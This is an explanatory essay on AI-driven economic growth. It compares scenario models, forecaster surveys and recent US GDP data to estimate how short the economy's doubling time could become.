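AI can speed up one task without immediately speeding up the rest of the work. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a post on Imas's blog Ghosts of Electricity, gives the example of a software developer who can write code twice as fast but still has to wait for reviews and attend meetings. AI may even slow down other steps if a company hasn't adapted its procedures. Moll and Imas likewise reject the idea that AI is like a million new workers joining the economy.

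Earlier technologies took decades to spread. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Rinehart (2026) gave the examples of farm tractors and electric power. He quoted the historian Paul David, who called the factory built around electric motors "a long-delayed and far from automatic business". Firms had to redesign their buildings before electricity helped much. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a well-known 2005 race.

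AI may spread faster because a company can start using a new model without building anything. According to the blog post, better tools and reorganisation should make the productivity gains visible "sooner than later". But using a model is only the first step. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) reports Imas and co-authors' argument that the timing of these gains depends both on when AI becomes competent at individual tasks and on when it can coordinate work within a firm. An AI system that could run the whole process would not have to wait for meetings, so the ability to coordinate could remove much of the delay that remains when AI can only do individual tasks.

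Governments could also slow automation by restricting AI or by requiring people to do certain jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu count regulation among the main reasons not to be confident in explosive growth. But they doubt that governments could prevent such growth for long, because this would generally take lasting agreement between countries and control over many separate developers. Countries and companies would have strong reasons to break the agreement, and training a given AI system keeps getting cheaper. Their argument applies better to a ban on AI development than to ordinary licensing rules, because a country can require a human doctor's signature without any agreement with its neighbours, although its own growth might suffer.

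Physical work may be harder to automate than office work. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* argues that automating all remote jobs would raise output significantly but probably wouldn't cause explosive growth by itself, because most jobs require someone to act in the physical world. This fits Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. Human walking, vision and dexterity improved over millions of years of evolution, which did not prepare people for chess or difficult mathematics.

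*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds physical tasks that are very hard to automate to Restrepo's model, in which computers eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work. If even one essential physical task would take an infinite amount of compute, people keep doing it however much compute there is. If the world's supply of compute is limited, the same happens when a task needs a very large but finite amount. The result follows from its assumptions, but it doesn't show whether any essential task is actually that hard. A robot that could rewire a house, even an expensive one, would show that rewiring isn't.

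### What people want and what the Earth can supply

Automation adds less to growth if people spend their extra income on things it can't provide. Moll and Imas mention messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and "relational goods", which people value partly because another person provides them. For example, a family that saves money on software might spend it on a human tutor. The tutor can teach a limited number of children, so the extra spending mostly raises the price of her lessons.

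As in the nursing example, the effect on growth depends on whether people would accept a substitute. Nobody knows how people ten times as rich would divide their spending, especially when the machines could be much better than today's.

Land and natural resources also stay scarce no matter how much compute there is. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that people who cite such limits rarely calculate how much growth the limits would still allow.

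The CES formula gives a rough answer. Suppose natural resources account for 5 percent of spending, the upper figure that Trammell and Korinek use. Suppose also that the supply of these resources stays fixed, nobody learns to use them more efficiently, and everything else becomes free.

| ε | Largest possible output (today = 1) | Yearly growth if the economy gets there in 15 years (percent) |
|---|---|---|
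| 0.2 | 2.1 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 22 |

Natural resources could therefore keep growth below 10 percent, but only if very little can replace them. The table's figures are also pessimistic because they leave out any new deposits, better crops or new ways to recycle metals. Elasticities estimated for capital and labour may not apply to resources, so there is no strong reason to prefer one row over another.

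Energy is different from land because people can produce more of it, though power stations and grids take years to build. Bayesian Investor expects limits of this sort to replace the shortage of labour after 2030. Suppose the energy supply can grow by 8 percent a year, and the economy gets 3 percent more output from each unit of energy every year. If nothing can replace energy, output can grow by at most about 11 percent a year. Even with energy as a bottleneck, the economy could still double in about six and a half years.

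### Who would buy the output

Firms have no reason to automate if they can't sell what the machines make. Ghosts of Electricity's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes the writer Martin Ford, who argued that full automation must eventually cause a mass-market economy to decline, because the people who lose their wages are also the customers.

When machines replace workers, total demand falls only if the people who gain the money once paid in wages neither spend nor invest it. If a carmaker replaces its workers with robots, the wages it saves become profits, payments to the robot makers or lower prices for car buyers. The people who gain might well buy different things from those the workers would have bought, so some firms that sell to ordinary households could fail even while total output rises.

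Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) argues in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* that automation on a very large scale would raise the share of output that goes into investment and reduce the share that people consume. Companies develop AI to earn a return, and much of that return ultimately comes from consumers. If the consumer market shrinks, there may be too little reward for further innovation, even if no money has disappeared from the economy. Public research funding and redistribution to people who would spend the money could each make up for some of this loss.

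Growth also depends on saving to pay for the machines. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) describes a model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde in which the growth rate depends on how saving responds to automation. In the model, households that live hand to mouth lose heavily. Trammell and Korinek, by contrast, found that saving wouldn't fall far enough to stop an acceleration. An economy doubles in about six years at 11.7% growth but takes more than thirty at 2.2%, so assumptions about saving deserve as much attention as assumptions about AI.

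### Slow experiments and broken links

Moll and Imas's last assumption, an explosion in technology, could be held back by the limits on automated research already described, especially the time experiments take. These limits would affect some fields much more than others. According to EconoTimes, scenarios by Imas and co-authors suggest that AI able to do all nonphysical work could raise scientific output 15-fold in computer science and statistics, but only twofold in some other fields.

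FAI's *The limits to explosive growth* adds that ideas are getting harder to find, citing Bloom and colleagues' estimate that American research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant. That is slow compared with the recent growth in AI chips, so if AI could do research well, research effort could for a time grow much faster than the difficulty of finding ideas.

Bottlenecks can delay the benefits of AI, and Jones warns that they may also speed up the harm, because damage to a single essential part of the economy can be very costly. He gives the example of someone using an AI system that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system. In the CES formula with an ε of 0.5, making a task that accounts for 2 percent of spending free and unlimited raises output by 2 percent, while losing 90 percent of that task lowers output by 15 percent. With an ε of 0.3,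 the gain is less than 1 percent and the loss is about half of all output.

A single attack would lower output until people repaired the damage, and growth could then resume. Attacks would hold down growth for many years only if they kept getting worse or if fear of them discouraged firms from using AI. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix weaknesses, so the overall effect could be positive or negative.

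### What GDP would miss

GDP might miss AI's benefits to health as well as the value of free services. Conversable Economist suggests that AI-assisted research on cancer, heart disease and other illnesses could give people alive today several more decades of healthy life, and that this might matter more than any effect on growth. If a cheap pill replaced an expensive operation, health care spending could fall while people lived longer. Slow GDP growth would therefore not prove that AI had done little for people.

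Moll has nevertheless used GDP as the measure in a bet. The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) is about whether American real GDP per person will grow by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet 60,000 dollars on fast growth, against 240,000 dollars from Moll and Andrew Ho. At these odds, MacAskill's side can expect to make money only if the chance of such growth is above 20 percent. Moll would win even if annual growth were 12 percent, which he and Imas consider extremely unlikely.

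## How short could the doubling time become, and by when?

Recent projections of AI's effect on growth imply doubling times of about three to about 35 years. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, sets out three scenarios for the United States in 2030. Epoch AI's GATE model simulates the world economy. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares an economy where AI only assists people with one where it can replace them. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reports what economists, AI experts, forecasters with excellent records and the general public expect.

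| Projection | Economy and date | Growth (percent a year) | Doubling time (years) | Key assumption | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | US, 2030 | 2.4 | 29 | People use AI for 4% of work | Scenario |
| Same, substantial | US, 2030 | 5.4 | 13 | People use AI for 12% of work | Scenario |
| Same, extreme | US, 2030 | 15.4 | 4.5 | People use AI for 30% of work | Scenario |
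| Epoch AI, GATE default | World, 2027 | 23 | 3.3 | About a fifth of world output goes into AI at once | Scenario |
| Same, with added frictions | World, when AI can do 40% of tasks | 12 | 6.1 | Investors are unsure and displaced workers find no new tasks | Scenario |
| Sytsma, AI as a tool | US-like economy, 2025–45 | 2.0 | 35 | AI only assists people | Scenario |
| Same, AI agents | US-like economy, 2025–45 | 4.6 (median), 5.8 (mean) | 15, 12 | AI can replace any worker | Scenario |
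| Karger and colleagues, economists | US, 2025–29 | 2.5 | 28 | None: overall expectation | Forecast |
| Same, economists | US, 2045–49 | 3.5 | 20 | AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030 | Conditional forecast |
| Same, AI experts | US, 2045–49 | 5.3 | 13 | As above | Conditional forecast |
| Moll and Imas | Advanced economies, next 10–15 years | 4–5 | 14–18 | Bottlenecks slow AI's effects | Baseline, not a forecast |

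The only unconditional forecast in the table is for near-ordinary growth. Every doubling time under ten years comes from a scenario, which only shows what would follow if its assumptions held.

In the extreme scenario, the American economy is growing fast enough in 2030 to double in 4.5 years, but it is only 49 percent larger than in 2024.

### How the Anthropic model reaches 15 percent

Korinek and colleagues divide jobs into those that AI can affect directly and those that it can't. The first group consists of management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62 percent of American workers. The second includes jobs like building and cleaning. Each scenario fixes how much of people's work AI can do by 2030, how often people use it for that work, and how much it saves when they do.

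| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can do (percent) | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| How often people use it for that work (percent) | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Share of all work that involves AI (percent) | 4 | 12 | 30 |
| Cost saving on that work (percent) | 26 | 36 | 55 |
| Part of that work that AI does alone (percent) | 50 | 75 | 90 |
| GDP in 2030 compared with no AI (percent) | +1.6 | +8.3 | +32.4 |

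The effect on productivity comes from a short formula:

gain in TFP ≈ labour's share of income × share of work that involves AI × saving,

where the saving is the fall in the natural logarithm of cost. In the extreme scenario the cost of a task falls by 55 percent, or 0.80 in logarithms, so the gain is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.80, or about 14 percent. The exact solution is 13.4 percent.

Most of the remaining rise in GDP comes from capital. When AI does a task alone, a machine replaces a person's work, so the economy needs more machines. In the extreme scenario, the economy has 56 percent more capital in 2030 than it would have without AI. GDP is 28 percent higher in continuous terms. Productivity adds roughly 13 points and extra capital adds 20, while unemployment subtracts about 5 because many office workers lose their jobs faster than other employers can hire them. The overall unemployment rate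 reaches 11.9 percent.

The extra capital is the hardest part of this scenario to believe. In the model, the capital stock is normally worth 3.5 years of GDP, so 56 percent more capital is worth about two years of GDP. The economy would have to build this in about three and a half years, on top of its usual investment. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they let capital grow faster than five years of saving at historical rates would allow, but argue that much of it would be compute, which companies can finance from abroad and build in a year or two. Falling chip prices would also lower the cost. But if the economy couldn't add any capital beyond its normal path, GDP would gain at most the 13 percent or so that comes from productivity.

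Faster research contributes almost nothing in the model, because research receives a fixed share of GDP and ideas take years to accumulate. The stock of ideas in 2030 is 0.6 percent larger than it would have been without AI. The model leaves out the feedback that produced a singularity within six years in Davidson and colleagues' simulation, and Korinek and colleagues say their estimate for research is probably too low.

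Without that feedback, growth of 15 percent could not last long. People used AI for about 1.4 percent of work in mid-2026, by the paper's estimate, and the extreme scenario raises this to 30 percent by 2030. That is about half of the model's maximum of 62 percent, the share of work in the affected occupations. Further growth would have to come from bigger savings on each task or from robots.

According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some economists who reviewed the model saw the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understated what was already visible in the data, and more than one thought AI might speed up technological progress more than the model allows.

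### How GATE turns compute into growth

GATE follows a loop, which Epoch AI describes in the model's documentation:

1. The world invests part of its output in chips and in research on better chips and software. This raises effective compute.
2. Some of the compute trains AI systems. The more training compute there is, the larger the share of tasks that AI can do.
3. The rest of the compute runs those systems, which determines how many AI workers there are for each task.
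4. AI workers and people together produce output, along with ordinary capital and, if the user wishes, a fixed resource such as land. Some of this output pays for the next round of investment.

Growth becomes very fast long before AI can do every task, even though the tasks are poor substitutes for one another (ε is about 0.6 in GATE's standard setting). To see why, suppose AI provides unlimited work on the tasks it can do. The CES formula then gives the following amounts of effective labour (the combined work of people and AI), compared with an economy without AI.

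| Tasks that AI can do (percent) | Effective labour if displaced workers move to other tasks | If they cannot move |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 40 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 5.8 | 2.9 |

Raising the share of tasks automated from 30 to 40 percent increases effective labour by almost half if workers can move to the remaining tasks. If this took two years and capital kept up, output would grow by about 20 percent a year, or about 12 percent if workers couldn't move.

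Automation moves this quickly in GATE because the world invests so much. The model has a single planner who knows the future and chooses whatever investment makes people best off over time. Epoch AI notes that with the standard settings, the planner immediately puts 20 percent of world output into AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year. Actual capital spending on AI is close to $1 trillion. Epoch AI itself calls the resulting growth of 23 percent in 2027 extremely unlikely. The initial share falls only from 24 to 15 percent of world output when investors are uncertain about how much AI will be able to do and overlook some of the benefits of research.

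The model in *GATE* (2025) also leaves out all technological progress outside AI, which makes growth too slow. But it treats a computer program as a full substitute for a worker in any job, even one that would require a robot, which could make growth too fast. In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, Cunningham (2025) quotes Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, as saying that he does not personally expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years, although the model can produce that rate with reasonable settings.

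The dates in GATE depend on an investment boom that hasn't happened, so it is better evidence about what massive investment could do than about when growth will speed up.

### Tools or agents

Sytsma's model is closer to Jones's, because researchers produce ideas and AI can become a researcher. If AI remains a tool, each researcher gets more done, but the number of researchers still depends on population. If AI systems can work as agents, carrying out whole jobs without supervision, the number of researchers grows with compute.

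Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of each case with randomly chosen settings. Compared with tools, agents raised average growth between 2025 and 2045 by a mean of 3.8 percentage points and a median of 2.6. The mean is higher because growth exploded in a few simulations. In about 2 percent of simulations, the economy grew slightly more slowly with agents than with tools, because the agents were inefficient and had little compute.

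The averages also don't show when the two economies diverge, which takes 10 to 15 years in most simulations. But in simulations where agents make up at least 90 percent of researchers by 2045, growth is at least 25 percentage points higher than with tools, so the doubling time is under three years.

Much of this result follows from the assumptions. Sytsma points out that the tool economy is slower more or less by definition, because people remain its bottleneck. Ideas are also much easier to find in the model than Jones's β of 3 implies. The result depends most on how many AI workers a given amount of compute can run, and Sytsma's highest value for this is a thousand times the lowest. Because the number of AI workers is so uncertain, the model is a poor guide to the doubling time, though its results suggest that replacing researchers would matter far more than assisting them.

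### What forecasters expect

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. They asked for overall forecasts and for forecasts that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid case, AI does most cognitive and physical tasks better than people and just as cheaply and reliably. Robots can help in any home or factory.

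| Median forecast of US growth (percent a year) | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Accurate forecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

Even with rapid progress, the median economist expects output to take about 20 years to double in the late 2040s. The economists gave the rapid case a 14 percent chance. They were much less sure how fast output would grow in that case, and the median economist saw a one-in-ten chance of growth above 7 percent a year.

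The survey closed before the advances in mathematics and AI research described earlier, so the 14 percent may be out of date. This matters less for the forecasts that already assume rapid progress. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive, so better AI may not bring their forecasts much closer together. The sample is a weakness, since only about 3 percent of the experts contacted completed the survey.

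The speed at which people adopt AI may explain the large gap between these forecasts and the extreme scenario. If AI becomes as capable as in that scenario but people use it 20 percent of the time instead of 60, the productivity gain by 2030 falls from about 14 percent to 5. Economists in the survey often cited slow adoption as a reason for expecting ordinary growth.

The public's answers are harder to reconcile. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do by 2030, how much people would use it and how much time it would save. With the median answers as inputs, the model predicts GDP about 10 percent higher than without AI, close to the substantial scenario, in which growth exceeds 5 percent. Yet in Karger and colleagues' survey, the public expected growth of 2.4 percent. Either the model overestimates how much AI progress raises growth, or people don't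 work out what their own expectations about AI imply.

People in the AI industry have predicted much faster growth. Moll and Imas mention Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has suggested that AI could push growth to 10 or 15 percent a year, a doubling time of seven or five years. The essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that growth could reach 30 percent or more within a decade. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100 percent a year. The phrase could also describe slower growth, since two doublings in a decade would take about 15 percent a year.

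Earlier estimates looked as far ahead as 2100. In a 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, Tom Davidson judged explosive growth by then plausible but far from certain. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance at about 50 percent in a 2023 review, provided that someone develops AI able to replace human labour broadly. Neither estimate implies that growth will explode by 2030 or 2040, and both rest on judgement, because no economy at the technological frontier has ever grown this fast for long.

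### Why one formula gives such different answers

At the cautious end of the debate, Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add 0.07 percentage points a year to American TFP growth over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expect 0.68 points, about ten times as much. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* shows that both estimates come from multiplying the same four quantities.

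| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks that AI could affect (percent) | 20 | 60 | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks worth automating (percent) | 23 | 50 | 2.2 |
| Cost saving on each (percent) | 27 | 40 | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the value of such work (percent) | 53.5 | 57 | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years (percent) | 0.66 | 6.8 | about 10 |

None of the differences is enormous, but they all go in the same direction and multiply to a factor of ten. If American growth would otherwise be 2 percent a year and rose by just these amounts, the doubling time would fall from 34.7 years to 33.5 with Acemoglu's figures, or to 26 with Aghion and Bunel's.

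Korinek and colleagues use essentially the same formula for productivity, so it can produce anything from Acemoglu's 0.66 percent to the extreme scenario's 14 percent, depending on the inputs.

Acemoglu's second input looks the most dated. The 23 percent comes from a study of what it would cost to automate tasks with computer vision, and the price of AI has fallen a lot since. Korinek and colleagues' readings for mid-2026 provide a rough check. If people use AI for 1.4 percent of work and the saving is between 0.30 and 0.45 in logarithms, AI has already raised productivity by 0.25 to 0.4 percent in about two years. That would be between a third and three-fifths of the gain Acemoglu allowed for the whole decade. The readings are approximate and the savings are partly assumed, but they suggest that Acemoglu's total is too low.

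Aghion and Bunel also estimated AI's effect by comparing it with earlier technologies, as Cunningham summarises. AI would add 0.8 percentage points to annual productivity growth if it resembles the spread of computers in the United States in the late 1990s, and 1.3 if it resembles electricity in Europe in the 1920s. An estimate made this way can't exceed the largest effect of any earlier technology. Like the formula, this method largely leaves out AI systems that make discoveries of their own.

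### From American growth to world growth

Most of these projections are for the United States. American output is a little over $30 trillion a year, according to Anthropic, and the IMF puts world output at $118 trillion at market exchange rates or $210 trillion at purchasing power parity. The United States is therefore about a quarter of the world economy at market exchange rates and about a seventh at purchasing power parity.

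World growth is the average of national growth rates, weighted by each country's share of output. At market exchange rates the world economy grew by 2.9 percent in 2025. If American growth is 2 percent, the rest of the world must be growing by about 3.2 percent:

¼ × 2 + ¾ × 3.2 = 2.9.

Now let American growth rise to 15 percent while nothing changes elsewhere:

¼ × 15 + ¾ × 3.2 = 6.15.

The doubling time of American GDP falls from 35 years to less than five, but that of world GDP falls only from 24 years to 11.

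| Growth | World doubling time at market exchange rates (years) | At PPP (years) |
|---|---|---|
| US at 2 percent, others as now | 24 | 20 |
| US at 5.4 percent, others as now | 18 | 17 |
| US at 15 percent, others as now | 11 | 13 |
| Every country at 15 percent | 4.6 | 4.6 |

In the baseline, world GDP grows 1.8 percent a year and doubles in 38 years. The same 13 extra percentage points of American growth would shorten that doubling time to about 14 years.

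The American share of world output would rise each year, so world growth would gradually speed up. At market exchange rates, world output would double after about nine years, and the United States would by then produce about half of it. At PPP, doubling would take about eleven years.

Other countries would probably grow faster too. They could use the same AI models, since software is nonrival, and they would sell more to a richer United States. But each country would need its own compute, or access to someone else's, and its firms would have to reorganise. A world doubling time under five years requires the boom to spread to most large economies, because a boom in the United States alone would not be enough, even at a pace no advanced economy has ever sustained.

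### How fast could machines build machines?

Once machines can do all work, the speed at which they reproduce sets the limit. In a technical note, Coefficient Giving gives the same equation for full automation as Trammell and Korinek. Without further improvements in technology, output grows at

s · q − δ,

where q is the yearly output of a unit of machinery, and s and δ are again the shares of output invested and of machinery worn out. An economy can't invest more than it produces, so growth can never exceed q − δ. The figures below assume that 5 percent of machinery wears out each year.

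| Yearly output per dollar of machinery | Doubling time if the economy invests 20% of output (years) | If it invests 50% | If it invests everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.29 | 97 | 7.5 | 2.9 |
| $0.50 | 14 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| $1 | 4.6 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| $2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The first row matches the ratio of output to capital in Korinek and colleagues' model of today's American economy, where capital includes houses and roads. If automated machinery produced no more per unit of capital, an economy with ordinary investment would take about a century to double, even without needing workers. Full automation produces very fast growth only if machines earn back their cost quickly or if people are willing to consume a much smaller share of output.

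The last column is an upper limit for a given technology, because it leaves nothing for consumption. It doesn't show how productive the machinery could become. Some bacteria can double in about twenty minutes when food is plentiful, so physics doesn't require copying to take years. But a bacterium builds itself from materials already around it, while a robot factory needs mines, chip plants and power stations, which all have to grow together.

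Building everything at once also wastes resources. In Epoch AI's GATE model, new capital costs more the faster it is built. With the model's adjustment time set to one year, an economy that invests an amount equal to its whole capital stock in a single year ends up with only 73 percent more capital, before depreciation.

Rapid doubling couldn't continue for long on Earth either. Sunlight delivers several thousand times as much energy as people now use, enough for about twelve doublings if output per unit of energy stays the same. At one doubling every two years, the economy would reach that limit in about 25 years. GATE also caps the world's total computing, because chips give off heat that must be dissipated.

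### What the data show so far

American growth is still ordinary. The official estimate for the second quarter of 2026 is an annual rate of 2.2 percent, revised up from 1.5 percent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk calls for GDP growth above 3.3% next year* (2026). At 2.2 percent a year, output doubles in 32 years. Musk's guess of more than 3.3 percent for 2027 would still be well within the range of past US growth. So would the 3 to 4 percent a year that Gad Levanon expects through 2031 if there is no recession, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026).

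Part of this growth comes from building data centres, but less than the size of the boom suggests. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman uses the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom. He reports that by the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend. About 75 percent of the extra equipment and construction was imported, so it added to other countries' GDP. The boom has also raised interest rates, which discourages other investment such as housing.

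Furman estimates that the data centre boom by itself has raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent, or roughly eight weeks of normal growth. The accompanying rise in share prices, which makes people spend more, brings the total to 0.6 percent. If both disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year.

EconoTimes also links to a report with a larger figure, which says AI-related capital spending added 1.39 percentage points to American growth over the year to September 2026. If that figure includes imported equipment, removing 75 percent leaves about 0.35 points, which is much closer to Furman's estimate.

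These effects come from spending money on AI and would be much the same if the data centres stood idle. Furman's calculation deliberately leaves out productivity gains from using AI. He sees the beginning of a small increase in productivity, but calls the signs debatable and says you have to "squint" to see them. This fits the total gain of 0.25 to 0.4 percent calculated above, which would be hard to tell apart from normal fluctuations in the statistics.

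Ordinary growth in 2026 doesn't rule out any of Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios, because they all start from the same readings in mid-2026 and almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027. A survey that measured the share of work involving AI once or twice a year could begin to separate the scenarios well before GDP data could. To rise from 1.4 percent to the levels in the scenarios by 2030, that share would have to double about every 28 months in the modest scenario, every 14 months in the substantial one and every nine or ten months in the extreme one.

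The public wager in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* is about whether American GDP per person will rise by 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033. In the extreme scenario, GDP grows at a continuous rate of 15.4 percent, which is 16.6 percent over a year, or about 16 percent per person. MacAskill's side would win by the start of 2030 in that scenario. In the substantial scenario, growth would still have to almost triple in the following four years for his side to win.
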